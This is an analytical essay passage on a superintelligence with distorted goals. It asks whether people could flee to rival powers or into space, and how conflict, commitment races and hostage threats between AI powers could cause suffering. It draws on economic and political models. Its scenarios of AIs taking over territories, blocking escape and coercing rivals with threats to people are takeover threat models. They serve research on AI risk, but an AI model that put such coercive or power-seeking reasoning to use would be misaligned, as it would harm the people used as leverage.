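Governments can already restrict an AI, at least briefly. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, the United States temporarily blocked exports of Anthropic's Mythos model, then lifted the block because it feared losing its narrow lead over China. The block was prompted by concern that people could use the model for cyberattacks, which are much easier to recognise as harmful than a high contentment reading.

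The same article argues that near-parity between the US and China makes an agreement more likely, on the grounds that nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since a second country acquired them. In September 2026 President Trump was still talking about winning, but that month the two countries also agreed to talk. Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported plans for a channel on AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November.

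The incident channel could prevent some mistakes about attribution. If an American AI attacked a Chinese network without orders, Washington could explain this before Beijing retaliated. The channel would be much less useful against a distorted AI that caused no recognisable incident. Talking also doesn't allow either country to inspect the other's data centres or halt a project there.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director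 as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*).

Of these measures, outside audits have the best chance of detecting a distorted goal. Auditors who could read the training code might catch a flipped sign like the one in OpenAI's 2019 accident. They would be less likely to notice a bad measure of welfare or a dangerous pattern in harmless-looking data. If they did find something wrong, the company could still carry on.

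## Could people flee to a rival power or be sheltered by one?

Even if neither rival AIs nor human states can stop a superintelligence with distorted goals, some of its victims might escape. They would need to be able to leave its domain for another power's (exit), and the new power would have to protect them from the old one (shelter). Hardly anyone has written about this kind of escape. The closest work consists of theories about moving between towns and states, a recent economic model of flight between superintelligences, and the history of states that closed their borders after losing too many people.

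### Voting with one's feet

Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argued that families can choose where to live much as they choose what to buy. Towns offer different mixes of schools, beaches, policing and taxes, and each family moves to the one that suits it best. Their moves reveal what they want, so governments don't have to guess.

Tiebout needed strong assumptions for this. He assumed that people can move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from, and live on dividends, so nobody has to stay for a job. He also assumed that one town's services don't affect its neighbours, and that each town has an ideal size and tries to attract newcomers only when it is below that size. In *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, Bewley (1981) found that a rigorous version of the theory works only under very special assumptions, which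 make public services essentially private goods. In more general cases, there may be no equilibrium, or only a wasteful one.

People under a contentment maximiser would be far from Tiebout's ideal. The AI could control what they knew about other territories, and they might have only four or five to choose from. It might also pursue anyone who left.

*Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) compares exit, or leaving, with "voice", which means complaining in the hope of improving things. Among the Nambikuara of Central Brazil, families who thought their chief too demanding joined another band, so no chief could gain much power. Montesquieu hoped for a similar restraint on European kings, who would have little to seize once merchants could hold their wealth in bills of exchange and send it abroad without a trace.

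Hirschman also notes that forest societies that relied on exit were no match for centralised societies that gave their members no way out. He adds that letting dissenters emigrate strengthens an authoritarian regime in the short run, because those who leave are the most likely to have protested. Losing protesters matters less under a contentment maximiser, which would ignore them anyway, but rescuers from outside might lack the help of people who had already left.

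### A model of AIs that want what people make

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. The AI in Thompson's model gives human welfare no weight. Its goal is to make paperclips, and it needs zinc, which humans own, so it can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson works through four cases, making the humans' position weaker each time.

He begins with humans who can still punish the AI. It would gain more by stealing zinc than by buying it, but they could take the zinc back, fine the AI or limit its electricity. They will do so only if the sanction harms them less than the theft does. If a theft does them 10 units of harm and the sanction would do 4, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. If the sanction would do 15, the AI expects no punishment and steals it.

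Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. People can respond to a theft by moving part of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The encounter now repeats indefinitely, and the AI can also choose what Thompson calls skimming, which means taking little enough that people prefer to stay. Let $S$ be what the AI gets in a period when it steals everything, $T$ what it gets in a period when it skims, and $s$ what it gets in each later period after people have fled, with $S > T > s$. Its discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is how much it values income in the next period relative to income now.

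Skimming for ever is worth $T/(1-\delta)$. Stealing is worth $S$ at once and $s$ in every later period, because people who suffer one theft never return. The AI therefore skims if

$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \geq S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ and rearranging gives

$$\delta(S-s) \geq S-T.$$

The left-hand side is the discounted loss from driving people away, and the right-hand side is the extra income from stealing now. If $S$ is 10, $T$ is 6 and $s$ is 2, the condition becomes $8\delta \geq 4$, so the AI skims if it values the next period at least half as much as this one.

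In the third case, people have nowhere to go, perhaps because the AIs collude or because one of them is far stronger than the rest. Thompson borrows here from Olson (1993), whose *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* distinguishes roving bandits, who plunder and move on, from stationary bandits, who settle and rob the same people every year. In China in the 1920s, most people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently preferred his heavy taxes to raids by roving bandits. A stationary bandit has what Olson calls an encompassing interest in his territory because he gets a share of whatever it produces. He therefore gains by leaving people a reason to work and by protecting them from other thieves. If he takes a third of all income, he gains by spending on roads or policing until the last unit spent raises total income by three units.

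A patient AI treats Thompson's trapped humans similarly. It taxes them because they would make less zinc in later periods if it took everything. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. Some researchers have proposed building short-sighted AIs to stop them seeking power or resisting shutdown. Thompson warns against this because a powerful AI that cared little about the future would have more reason to take everything at once.

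The last case is a single encounter with an AI that has no lasting stake in the people it meets. Thompson adapts a model of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Humans protect themselves by making only enough zinc for their own use, which leaves almost nothing to steal. The AI can then ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they will make later. It pays when $\beta E \geq I$, where $E$ is the value of trade, $I$ is the value of ignoring the humans, and $\beta$ is the value of later zinc relative to zinc now. If $E$ is 6 and $I$ is 3, $\beta$ must be at least one half.

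Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: humans can't impose credible sanctions, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

### How much do the rivals help?

The condition for the AI to take only a little is the same with or without rivals. Its later income falls to $s$ in both cases, because people leave if there are rivals and produce little if there aren't. Rivals therefore make the AI no gentler if the two falls are equally large, but they help if flight would reduce its income more than discouragement would. Suppose $s$ is 2 when people can flee and 5 when they are trapped. To hold back, the AI must value the next period at least 50% as much as this one if people can flee, and at least 80% as much if they can't. Thompson's model ranks the payoffs without fixing their sizes, so it doesn't show how large this benefit is.

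The benefit of exit is clearer after a theft. Suppose people lose 10 units per period when the AI steals everything and 5 under a rival. Over ten periods, people who can't leave lose 100 units, while people who flee after the first theft lose 55. But the model assumes that the rival takes less. Thompson suggests that it might need less zinc, be more benevolent or have a comparative advantage in stealing. If every AI would take everything, people would lose 10 units per period wherever they went, and threatening to leave wouldn't deter theft.

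Rivals that offer people refuge could also give an AI a reason to rob them before they leave. Olson points out that an autocrat who expects to rule only briefly will confiscate any asset worth more than the tax he could collect on it before he falls. An AI with dangerous neighbours may be in that position. Suppose it would value the next period at 80% of this one if its rule were secure, but has only a 60% chance of still holding its territory by then. Its effective discount factor is $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, just under the threshold of one half, so it steals.

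### When the goal is about the people themselves

The economist Tyler Cowen never found Olson's theory fully convincing. In his 2006 Marginal Revolution post *Are stationary bandits better?*, he objects that much of it treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, and he names Stalin and Mao as real-life stationary bandits. Mass starvation under both rulers did not maximise tax revenue. Rulers who want something other than wealth may have much less reason to look after their subjects.

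The same objection applies to Thompson's model when the AI has a distorted goal. He argues that an AI that owned people would be a "rational slave-owner". If it were patient, it would give them food, healthcare and education whenever these increased what it could extract over the long run, and it would avoid torture that reduced their output. This gives people some protection against an AI whose goal is to obtain zinc. But the output a contentment maximiser seeks is a sensor reading, and if an agonising implant could hold readings above 80 using the fewest resources, the AI would have reason to use it despite the agony.

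People would also lose their bargaining power. They can refuse to mine zinc, but an implant would produce a contentment reading whether or not they cooperated.

Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf preying on elk. But a rancher also fences his cattle in, and an AI could similarly keep people from leaving. An AI that wants people's output loses some of it when they leave, but may be able to replace their labour with machines. An AI that wants the people themselves has more reason to block the exits and pursue anyone who gets out, because it loses the very thing it values when they leave.

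However, the contentment maximiser might not guard everyone equally. A person stuck at a reading of 40 adds nothing to its score and takes up food and space, so it might let them go, or kill them if that took fewer resources. It would have reason to keep a person at 95, even if the sensor is wrong and they are in agony. The AI might therefore try hardest to keep some of the people who most needed to escape.

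The AI's goal might allow a deal, since contented people add to its score wherever they live. A host could offer to let refugees keep their sensors, so that those whose readings stayed above 80 would still count. But people who were free to grieve, worry and quarrel would often fall below 80, and the AI would predict this before letting them go.

The AI could also replace the people it lost. Suppose its territory is full at two billion people. If a million escape, it can raise or build a million more. The refugees are safe, but just as many people live under distorted rule, so exit may do little to lower total suffering even when the border is open. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, cites a poem in which Bertolt Brecht jokingly wonders whether it might be simpler for the East German government to dissolve the people and elect another, which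 an AI that could create minds might actually do.

If making new people took fewer resources than guarding existing ones, the AI might not bother to chase anyone who fled. But if it still had room to expand, it could use both the replacements and the refugees, so it would have reason to pursue people even while making more.

### How East Germany closed its border

About 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and August 1961, according to German History in Documents and Images. Departures peaked at about 330,000 in 1953, the year of a workers' uprising. The City of Berlin's *Construction of the Berlin Wall* reports that around half of those who left over the whole period were under 25, and that about 200,000 people left in 1960 alone. By then the state was close to social and economic collapse. About half a million people crossed between the two halves of Berlin every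 day, so they could compare living conditions.

On 15 June 1961 East Germany's leader, Walter Ulbricht, declared that nobody intended to build a wall. Construction began on 13 August. Afterwards, most of the people allowed to leave were of retirement age. The Berlin Wall Foundation's *Flight & Division* reports that about 787,000 people reached the West between the building of the Wall and its fall in November 1989. That is about 28,000 a year, compared with about 220,000 a year before the Wall, so closing the border cut emigration by roughly seven-eighths but never stopped it.

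East Germany let people leave once it no longer needed their work. An AI that maximises contentment might similarly release people whose contentment scores it couldn't raise above 80.

A state can also respond to emigration by becoming a better place to live. Hirschman compares East Germany with Ireland, where emigration reached 15 per thousand people a year in the late 1950s, the highest rate in a century. The Irish government adopted a plan to develop the economy, and emigration fell considerably in the 1960s. Hirschman leaves open whether the plan caused the drop or Britain's troubled economy had become less attractive.

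Thompson's AI can trade, skim or steal, but it can't close its border to stop people leaving. Suppose an open border forces it to limit its takings to 6 units a period, while a closed one would let it take 7. Given the option, it would close the border if guards and fences used less than 1 unit a period. Closing the border would probably benefit a superintelligence whose surveillance and robot guards need few resources, and the benefit grows with each concession that rivals would otherwise force it to make.

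Something similar happened to Russian peasants, who were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. According to Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, the Russian state paid its soldiers in land, but land was plentiful and workers were scarce, so the new landowners competed fiercely for peasants. Many peasants left for newly conquered areas to the east and southeast. As long as they could move freely, competition would push up their earnings until landowners had little left to live on. Under pressure from the soldiers, the government gradually took away the right to move. Domar's general rule is that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can never all exist together, though any two can.

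Domar's hypothesis doesn't fit every case. The Black Death made workers scarce in England too, but serfdom did not return there. Domar suggests a political reason, which is that the landowners who had lost the most peasants wanted free movement so they could attract new ones. In Russia, the great magnates favoured free movement because they could outbid the soldiers for peasants. The economists Klein and Ogilvie tested Domar's idea on Bohemia and found that economic fundamentals helped to shape serfdom, although political and other factors can matter too.

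A world of several AIs might divide in the same way. The powers that attracted people would want open borders, and those that lost people would want to close them. An AI with distorted goals would probably lose people, and it would need to control only its own side of the border to stop them from leaving.

East Germany's wall fell in 1989, after large numbers of people had fled through other countries and others had demonstrated in the major cities. Hirschman credits the combination with bringing down the regime. Flight and protest would be much less of a threat to an AI that guarded its borders with machines and didn't depend on its subjects' work.

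### What would shelter require?

People would first need a route out that could carry everyone. If a distorted AI ruled two billion people and they left at East Germany's peak rate of 330,000 a year, it would take about 6,000 years for all of them to leave. It would take about 11 years at half a million a day, the rate at which people used to cross between the halves of Berlin. Mass escape over an open land border is therefore physically possible, but the AI would have plenty of time to react.

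A host must also be willing to take refugees. In Tiebout's theory, towns that have reached their ideal size try to keep newcomers out, and Hirschman notes that states regulate entry as well as exit. A superintelligence with no use for human labour would have no economic reason to welcome anyone, and a paperclip maximiser would want the space refugees took up for paperclips. The keenest hosts would be AIs with goals about people, but these include other distorted AIs as well as sound ones. An AI that maximised expressions of gratitude, for instance, might send ships to collect refugees and never let them leave.

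Even a host with sound goals would have reason to be careful about admitting refugees. A refugee's implant might send the AI that installed it everything the refugee saw. The host might have to remove the implant at the border, and some refugees might not survive the removal.

The host would then have to resist demands to send people back. Strong defences make this easier, but they also make it harder to free people who can't get out. An AI that could block any invasion could shelter refugees safely even if it could not conquer the territory they came from. It could still be pressured in other ways, such as through a trade embargo or threats against relatives who had stayed behind. It might also agree to return anyone who crossed, to keep good relations with its neighbour.

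Finally, the host needs sound goals. If each of five AIs has an independent 20% chance of distortion, people under a distorted one have a 99.8% chance that at least one of the other four is sound. If there is a 50% chance that all five turn out the same way, the chance of a sound alternative falls to about 50%. Refugees may also find it hard to recognise a sound host when they reach one. They would probably know little about the territories outside, and a prosperous territory full of contented people would look much like the one they had left.

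### Digital minds

Some victims of a distorted AI might be digital minds, either created by the AI or uploaded, which means copied from human brains. Bostrom imagines that an upload might be enhanced until it became superintelligent and took over the world, but most uploads would be in a much weaker position because someone else would own the hardware they ran on.

An AI that controls the hardware a digital mind runs on can pause the mind, read its memories for any plan to escape, or delete it. The mind can leave only as data sent over a network, which the AI probably controls too. Escaping unnoticed is harder for a digital mind than for a person, because it can't do anything unless the hardware runs it.

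Copying also makes escape less useful. If someone smuggles out copies of a thousand captive minds, the copies gain a free life, but the originals are still captive. The originals are no better off unless someone also frees them or shuts them down, and even then the AI could restore captive versions from backups.

Copying would also let a distorted AI take people from territories it didn't rule. If it stole the file of an upload who lived under a sound AI, it could run a copy under its own conditions while the original stayed at home, unaware. A host that sheltered digital minds would therefore have to protect their data as carefully as its borders. A single theft could create many victims, because the distorted AI could run as many copies as its hardware allowed.

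Digital minds would be easier to shelter than humans in some ways, if they could get out. They need no food or air, a host could store millions of them in a small space, and they would be hard to find among other data. A person who foresaw the danger could also leave a backup with a trusted power in advance. Some version of them would then live in safety, but this would not help the one who was captured.

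### Could people escape into space?

People with no safe host on Earth might try to leave the planet. Even an AI that didn't care about them would have reason to stop them, because an independent colony within reach would mean it was no longer a singleton. The best time to leave would be before the AI controlled the launch sites, but few people might believe then that there was anything to flee from.

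No physical object can travel faster than light, so a head start can be valuable. Suppose refugees leave for a star $D$ light years away at a fraction $v$ of the speed of light, and a pursuer leaves $h$ years later at a fraction $w$. Ignoring the time each ship needs to speed up and slow down, the refugees take $D/v$ years to arrive, and the pursuer arrives $h + D/w$ years after they left. The refugees have this many years to prepare:

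$$h - D\left(\frac{1}{v} - \frac{1}{w}\right).$$

The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away. With a ten-year head start, refugees travelling at half the speed of light would have nearly six years there before a pursuer at 99% of the speed of light arrived. If they chose a star 20 light years away, the pursuer would get there almost ten years before them. If the pursuer is faster, a more distant refuge leaves less time to prepare, but the loss is small when their speeds are close. Refugees travelling at 90% of the speed of light would have about nine and a half years at the nearest star and eight at the one 20 light years away.

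Refugees travelling at a tenth of the speed of light in ships designed by humans would take 42 years to reach even the nearest star, and a fast pursuer would arrive 28 years before them. A superintelligence could spend years improving its engines and still overtake them. It might also have sent machines to the nearby stars long before anyone tried to escape.

Even far away, the refugees would have little warning of an attack. They can't see the pursuer's ship leave until light from the launch reaches them, and a ship travelling at 99% of the speed of light would arrive soon after. At the nearest star, they would have about 15 days between seeing the launch and the ship's arrival.

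Distance probably favours the defender once a colony is well established. The colony can draw on the energy and materials of a whole planetary system, while an attacker has only what it brought or can gather nearby. The attacking machines would also have to wait at least 8.4 years for new orders from home, the time a message takes to travel there and back. But refugees who arrived only six years before the attackers might have built little more than a camp.

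How well distance protects people also depends on the AI's goal. A paperclip maximiser that treated the colony as a threat could crash a fast object into it. A contentment maximiser would need the colonists alive, so its ships would have to carry fuel to slow down. If a rocket must weigh ten times as much at launch as when its fuel runs out to reach a given speed, it must weigh a hundred times as much if it also carries the fuel to stop. Bringing captives home would take even more energy, though the AI could avoid this by fitting implants and sensors where it found the colonists. Distance therefore protects people better against capture than against destruction, which is a reason to flee for someone who fears a fate worse than death.

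Digital minds could escape pursuit by travelling as radio or laser signals, since nothing can overtake light. But someone they trusted would have to be waiting with a receiver and a computer to run them.

Few people could leave by ship. A ship with 10,000 passengers would carry one millionth of a population of ten billion, so it would hardly change the amount of suffering on Earth. The escape would matter much more to someone who most fears that everyone will end up under distorted rule. If the passengers founded a colony whose population doubled every 50 years, it would pass ten billion after about a thousand years.

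The colonists would probably need a superintelligence of their own to build fast ships and defend themselves. If they took a copy of the one they were fleeing, or built another from the same design, they might bring the distorted goal with them.

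## How could conflict and threats between AI powers cause suffering?

People who reach a safe host, or who stay behind and wait for rescue, may still suffer if the powers around them go to war or use them as hostages. In the earlier comparison of one AI with several, $K$ stood for the suffering that conflict and threats add. With the invented numbers used there, several powers were better than one only if $K$ was below 4.25.

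### Why fight when a deal would be better?

War destroys resources, so two powers that could foresee its outcome would usually both gain by agreeing to that outcome without fighting. Suppose two AIs, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100 units to each of them. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would use up 10 units of each side's resources. On average, A would get 50 from a war and B would get 30. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70, and B the rest, is better for both.

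In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave reasons why even rational states might fight. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton builds on those reasons to explain how AGIs could end up in a war that every side would have preferred to avoid.

One reason AIs might fight is private information. Suppose A would win 95% of the time against a weak B but only 50% of the time against a strong one, and can't tell which it faces. A weak B would hand over the whole territory, worth 100, rather than fight. A strong B expects 40 from a war, so it will fight unless it keeps at least 40. If A demands 60, it gets 60 either way. If it demands everything, it gets 100 from a weak B, but a strong B fights, and A expects only 40 from that war. Demanding everything gets A more on average if the chance that B is weak is above one third. At even odds, A expects 70 from this demand, but it leads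 to war half the time.

B could prevent that war by proving its strength, but doing so might reveal weapons or weaknesses it needs to hide. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same kind of bargaining model to a conflict between humans and AGI. It argues that information failures are especially likely there because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems are hard to interpret, and humans and AIs analyse information differently. Two AIs might understand each other better than humans understand either of them, though an estimate of a fast-improving rival would soon be out of date.

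An expected shift in power can also lead to war. Suppose B will soon grow so strong that A's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2. A could then expect only 10 from a war, and B would have no reason to leave it more than 30. B might promise to always leave A 50, but nothing would make B keep the promise later. A can expect 50 from attacking now, so it attacks. If AIs did most AI research, power might shift this much within months.

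Some prizes can't be shared. Clifton's example is a holy site. Two countries could allot it by lottery, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless something bound it to. For AIs, the indivisible prize might be supremacy, since two rivals can't both be the singleton.

Finally, two AIs can fight because each committed to a demand before it knew the other's. If A and B have each irrevocably committed to taking at least 60 of the 100 units, they will fight even if each can now read the other's code.

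### What better technology could remove

AIs may be much better than states at proving their strength and keeping their promises. Clifton suggests that two AIs could make copies of themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report back only the information needed for a deal, so an AI could prove how likely it was to win a conflict without revealing its weapon designs. The AIs could also bind themselves to a treaty by jointly building a successor whose goal was to carry it out. If both wanted something that couldn't be divided, they could hold a lottery for it and have the successor enforce the result.

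Once AIs can easily prove their strength, the strongest do so to get better terms. An AI that shows nothing then looks weaker than it may be, so the moderately strong have a reason to prove their strength too, and so on down to the weakest. This doesn't always work, because an AI might be unable to prove its strength without also exposing a fatal weakness.

These solutions may also arrive too late, because early AIs might be able to start a destructive war well before they could redesign themselves or inspect a rival. An AI that could make itself easier to inspect might fall behind its rivals while it did so. Clifton adds that there may be limits no technology can overcome. Whether a huge AI civilisation would fight might depend on so many details that a rival could find out only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power.

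Incompatible commitments are harder to remove, because an AI may have to commit before it knows what others have committed to. Clifton suggests a partial remedy: AIs could agree in advance to bargain again under different rules if their commitments clash, and then again if that fails.

An AI might also value its rivals' losses, which would make it less willing to accept peace. Training could cause this by accident. If developers keep whichever AI scores highest relative to its opponents, an AI improves its chance of being kept by giving up 1 point to make an opponent lose 3. In the first example, A and B had a range of 20 units within which a deal was better for both. If each valued the other's loss half as much as its own gain, that range would shrink to about 7 units. If each valued the two equally, only one split would remain, and it would be no better than war for either side.

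### Would stronger AIs cause less suffering?

If an AI is going to defeat humanity anyway, people might suffer less if it is very strong. A strong AI could win in hours or days, while one only slightly stronger than its opponents would have to fight a long war with cruder weapons. The weaker AI might also need people afterwards, as workers or to learn how humans behave, while a strong one could build whatever it needed from scratch. Similarly, humans keep animals in factory farms partly because they can't yet make meat as cheaply without them.

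This argument is about one AI against humanity, and it works less well for AIs of similar strength. Suppose each side destroys the other's forces at a rate of $k$ times the size of its own. If the weaker side starts with a fraction $r$ of the stronger side's forces, it runs out of them after a time

$$t = \frac{1}{k}\,\text{artanh}(r).$$

The weaker side lasts about $0.1/k$ if it has a tenth of the stronger side's forces, and about $2.6/k$, or 26 times as long, if it has 99% of them. Two exactly equal sides would wear each other down without either ever winning.

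Better weapons raise $k$ and shorten the war, so two superintelligences might finish in a month a war that would take two weaker AIs years. But the powers in a multipolar world can't overrule each other, so $r$ may often be high. Strong defences would also lower $k$, so greater capability would shorten wars between these powers only if attack improved faster than defence.

A strong AI might also still have a use for people as hostages if one of its rivals cared about them. It could replace every worker with a machine, but it couldn't replace hostages this way, however advanced it became, because no rival would make concessions to protect a machine it didn't care about.

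The argument is weaker still for an AI whose goal is about people. If a contentment maximiser fought for ten years and then ruled for a million, the war would take up 0.001% of the total time. It would matter much more to people alive during the war, who might spend an eighth of their lives in it. A very capable AI might satisfy its goal with artificial substitutes for people, but a close enough substitute might suffer too. A weaker AI is also more likely to fail, and a failed rebellion could warn people in time to prevent the next one.

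### How a hostage threat works

A coercive threat is a commitment to cause harm unless the target meets a demand. A paperclip maximiser has no wish to hurt anyone, but if a sound AI would give up iron to save people from torture, the paperclip maximiser has a reason to threaten to torture them. DiGiovanni warns that AIs in conflict might cause harm as a tactic even if none of them wants it for its own sake, and that all of them could be worse off as a result.

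Suppose the paperclip maximiser captures some people and demands iron worth 10 units to it. Hurting them would use up 2 units of its resources, and it has bound itself to do so if the sound AI refuses. If the sound AI yields with probability $p$, the paperclip maximiser can expect

$$10p - 2(1-p),$$

which is positive if $p$ is above one sixth. Threatening therefore pays if the target yields more than one time in six.

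That formula leaves out the hostages' suffering. Suppose that suffering is 100 units if the threat is carried out, and that the sound AI yields one time in five. The paperclip maximiser then gains 0.4 units on average, while the hostages suffer 80 units on average.

The threat depends on the threatener being committed to carrying it out. Once the sound AI has refused, hurting the hostages only wastes 2 units, so a threatener free to change its mind would let them go, and a target that knew this could safely ignore the threat. This is why Clifton doubts that better commitment technology would make AI conflict less harmful overall. It would help AIs keep treaties, but it could also lead them to make more threats they then had to carry out.

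Threats become more tempting when carrying them out takes fewer resources. If hurting the hostages used up only 0.1 units, a threat would be worth making as long as the target gave in more than about one time in a hundred. The contentment maximiser would lose almost nothing by hurting hostages whose readings it can't raise to 80, since they don't count towards its score.

Digital minds would also be easy to take hostage in large numbers, since an AI with one stolen file could run a million copies of the same person. For the threat to work, the target would have to believe that the copies existed and could suffer. If the target wasn't sure, the threatener might make more copies to try to persuade it.

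### Never yielding, and the race to commit

A sound AI could commit to never giving in to threats. If it can prove this in advance, $p$ is zero and any threat would leave the threatener 2 units worse off, so a rational threatener won't make one and nobody suffers.

A policy of refusing threats might be worthwhile even if a rival tested it once by carrying out a threat. Suppose the AI with sound goals loses 10 units each time it gives in, and counts the hostages' suffering as a loss of 100. If one refusal would end all further threats, refusing is better than giving in eleven times, which would lose 110.

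But the policy fails if the threatener has already bound itself. The possible outcomes are as follows.

| Who is bound | What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | The target ignores an empty threat | 0 | 0 |
| Only the target | The threatener makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Only the threatener | The target yields | +10 | −10 |
| Both | The threatener hurts the hostages | −2 | −100 |

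In the commitment races problem, each side gains by being the first to commit and let the other know, so both have a reason to hurry. An AI that waits to learn what its rival has done may be too late to commit. If both commit before hearing from each other, the result is the outcome in the last row of the table, which is the worst for both.

An AI can end up carrying out a threat even when both sides reason sensibly. Let $q$ be the chance that the threatener has bound itself to make its threat whatever the target's policy is. A target that binds itself to refuse can expect to lose $100q$, while one that rivals know will yield loses 10, so refusing is better if $q$ is below 10%. A target that puts $q$ at 5% will therefore bind itself to refuse. If the threatener sees a 20% chance of the target yielding, it will bind itself to threaten, and the hostages will suffer when it carries out the threat.

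Worse threats make refusal harder to justify. If the hostages' suffering would be 1,000 units, the target should commit to refusing only if $q$ is below 1%. A threatener that expects its target to reason this way has a motive to threaten something worse.

A target can make threats unprofitable even if it sometimes gives in. Clifton mentions a method Yudkowsky proposed for bargaining between agents with different ideas of fairness. If A thinks a 50–50 split is fair and B demands 60, A accepts with a probability slightly below five in six, so B gets a little less than 50 on average. A target could treat threats the same way. If it yielded one time in seven, the threatener in the example would lose about 0.3 units on average. A rational threatener that knew this would not threaten it, and if a threat came anyway, the hostages would have a one-in-seven chance of being spared.

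The target also needs a way to tell threats from ordinary bargains. A neighbour whose mine pollutes a river might ask for payment to close it. Paying may be a fair exchange if the neighbour would have run the mine anyway, but the demand is a threat if it opened the mine only because someone would pay to have it closed. The neighbour can lie about what it would have done without the prospect of payment. Similarly, a contentment maximiser might switch to more painful implants, claim that they are more efficient, and ask what the sound AI would offer for gentler ones.

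### Who can threaten whom?

People are in most danger when a distorted AI threatens a sound one. The contentment maximiser already rules many people whom the sound AI cares about, so it can use them as hostages. It could threaten to hurt them unless it received resources or the return of refugees. It could also threaten to hurt them if anyone attacked, and a sound AI that could win a war might then decide not to start one. Hostages could therefore reduce the chance of rescue as well as adding to $K$.

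A sound AI could even make things worse for people controlled by an AI that is indifferent to them. With no sound AI nearby, a paperclip maximiser would kill everyone in its territory. If a neighbouring AI will give up resources to prevent suffering, the maximiser has a reason to keep some people alive and threaten to hurt them. It might instead trade them to the neighbour unharmed, which would be far better for them. But if a sound AI were known to trade for people, other AIs would have a reason to capture or breed more.

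A rival's threats against the distorted AI itself may or may not hurt the people in its territory. A rival could threaten to lower the contentment maximiser's score by killing or terrifying people, by jamming the sensors, which might hurt nobody, or by setting people free. A rival that didn't care about people would choose whichever took the fewest resources. An AI with a SignFlip would aim for the worst possible world, so a rival would have to threaten to make people happier. In the MisconfiguredMinds case, a rival could threaten to shut down the AI's suffering minds, which might be better for them than continuing to suffer.

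A sound AI's goal matches what is good for people much more closely than a distorted AI's does, so threats against that goal usually mean threats to hurt someone. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AGI might have reason to change its own goals so that it could bargain better, make threats or resist blackmail. (The orthogonality thesis is the idea that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.) This complicates the earlier argument that an AI will protect its goals. A sound AI might calculate that its people would be safer if it stopped caring about them and rivals could see that hurting them gained nothing. But an AI that had really stopped caring would have no reason to look after them.

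Two AIs that each cared only about their own country's people could threaten each other's populations, as nuclear-armed states do now. Such threats would be much less attractive if both AIs cared equally about everyone. If the threatener counts the hostages' 100 units of suffering as its own loss, it loses 102 units instead of 2 when it carries out the threat. Threatening is then worthwhile only if the target yields more than 91% of the time.

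Even rare threats could use up most of the margin in the earlier comparison. If there were a 5% chance of a threat against people everywhere, the target refused 80% of the time, and carrying out the threat caused 100 units of suffering, $K$ would equal 4.

### Could designers make threats harmless?

A surrogate goal is a harmless goal added to an agent's others so that threats target it instead of what matters. Clifton's example is an AI that responds to a threat to simulate clouds exactly as it would to a threat against what its overseer values. In the hostage example, the paperclip maximiser would threaten to simulate clouds unless it got the iron. The sound AI would still yield one time in five. The rest of the time, the paperclip maximiser would simulate clouds, so the expected suffering would fall from 80 units to zero.

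This works only if the threatener does at least as well by threatening the clouds as by threatening people. If simulating clouds used up 3 units and hurting people used up 2, the threatener would go back to hurting people. It would do the same if it thought the AI was less likely to yield over clouds. So the threatener must be able to check that the AI's concern for clouds is real, and the AI must have that concern before anyone threatens it.

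A surrogate goal strong enough to attract threats might also distort the AI's ordinary behaviour. The AI might spend resources preventing harmless simulations, or stop scientists from studying the weather. Designers would have to make it care about clouds only when someone used them as a threat. That goal is complicated to specify, which creates another opportunity for a near miss.

Other powers might also become more tolerant of threats, punishing an AI that took hostages but ignoring one that threatened to simulate clouds. Threats would then be safer to make, and the sound AI might lose more resources to them, although fewer people would suffer. A contentment maximiser that already had people it could hurt without lowering its score might still prefer to threaten to hurt them, because simulating clouds would use some computing power.

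A surrogate goal is a kind of safe Pareto improvement, an idea from a 2021 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. A Pareto improvement leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In their approach, the parties hand a decision to representatives, such as AI systems, and change the representatives' instructions so that the result is better for everyone. The parties don't have to agree first on who should get what.

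In the disputed territory example, A and B could let their negotiators bargain as usual but agree to hold a lottery instead of a war if the talks fail. A would have a 60% chance of winning the territory, the same as in a war. If the talks would have ended in war, A's expected share rises from 50 to 60 and B's from 30 to 40, because neither side loses 10 units to fighting. If the negotiators would have made a deal, they still make the same deal.

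It is hard to get them to bargain as before. Once failure leads only to a lottery, a negotiator has less to fear from a breakdown and may demand more. A would now refuse any deal that gave it less than 60, though it would have accepted 50 to avoid a war. B might then be worse off than under the old arrangement and refuse to take part. Each side therefore needs to know that the other's negotiator still treats failure as if it meant war, and that the loser will accept the lottery's result. Clifton notes that this version of the idea relies on strong abilities to commit and to disclose information. Early AIs might lack those abilities when they most need them.

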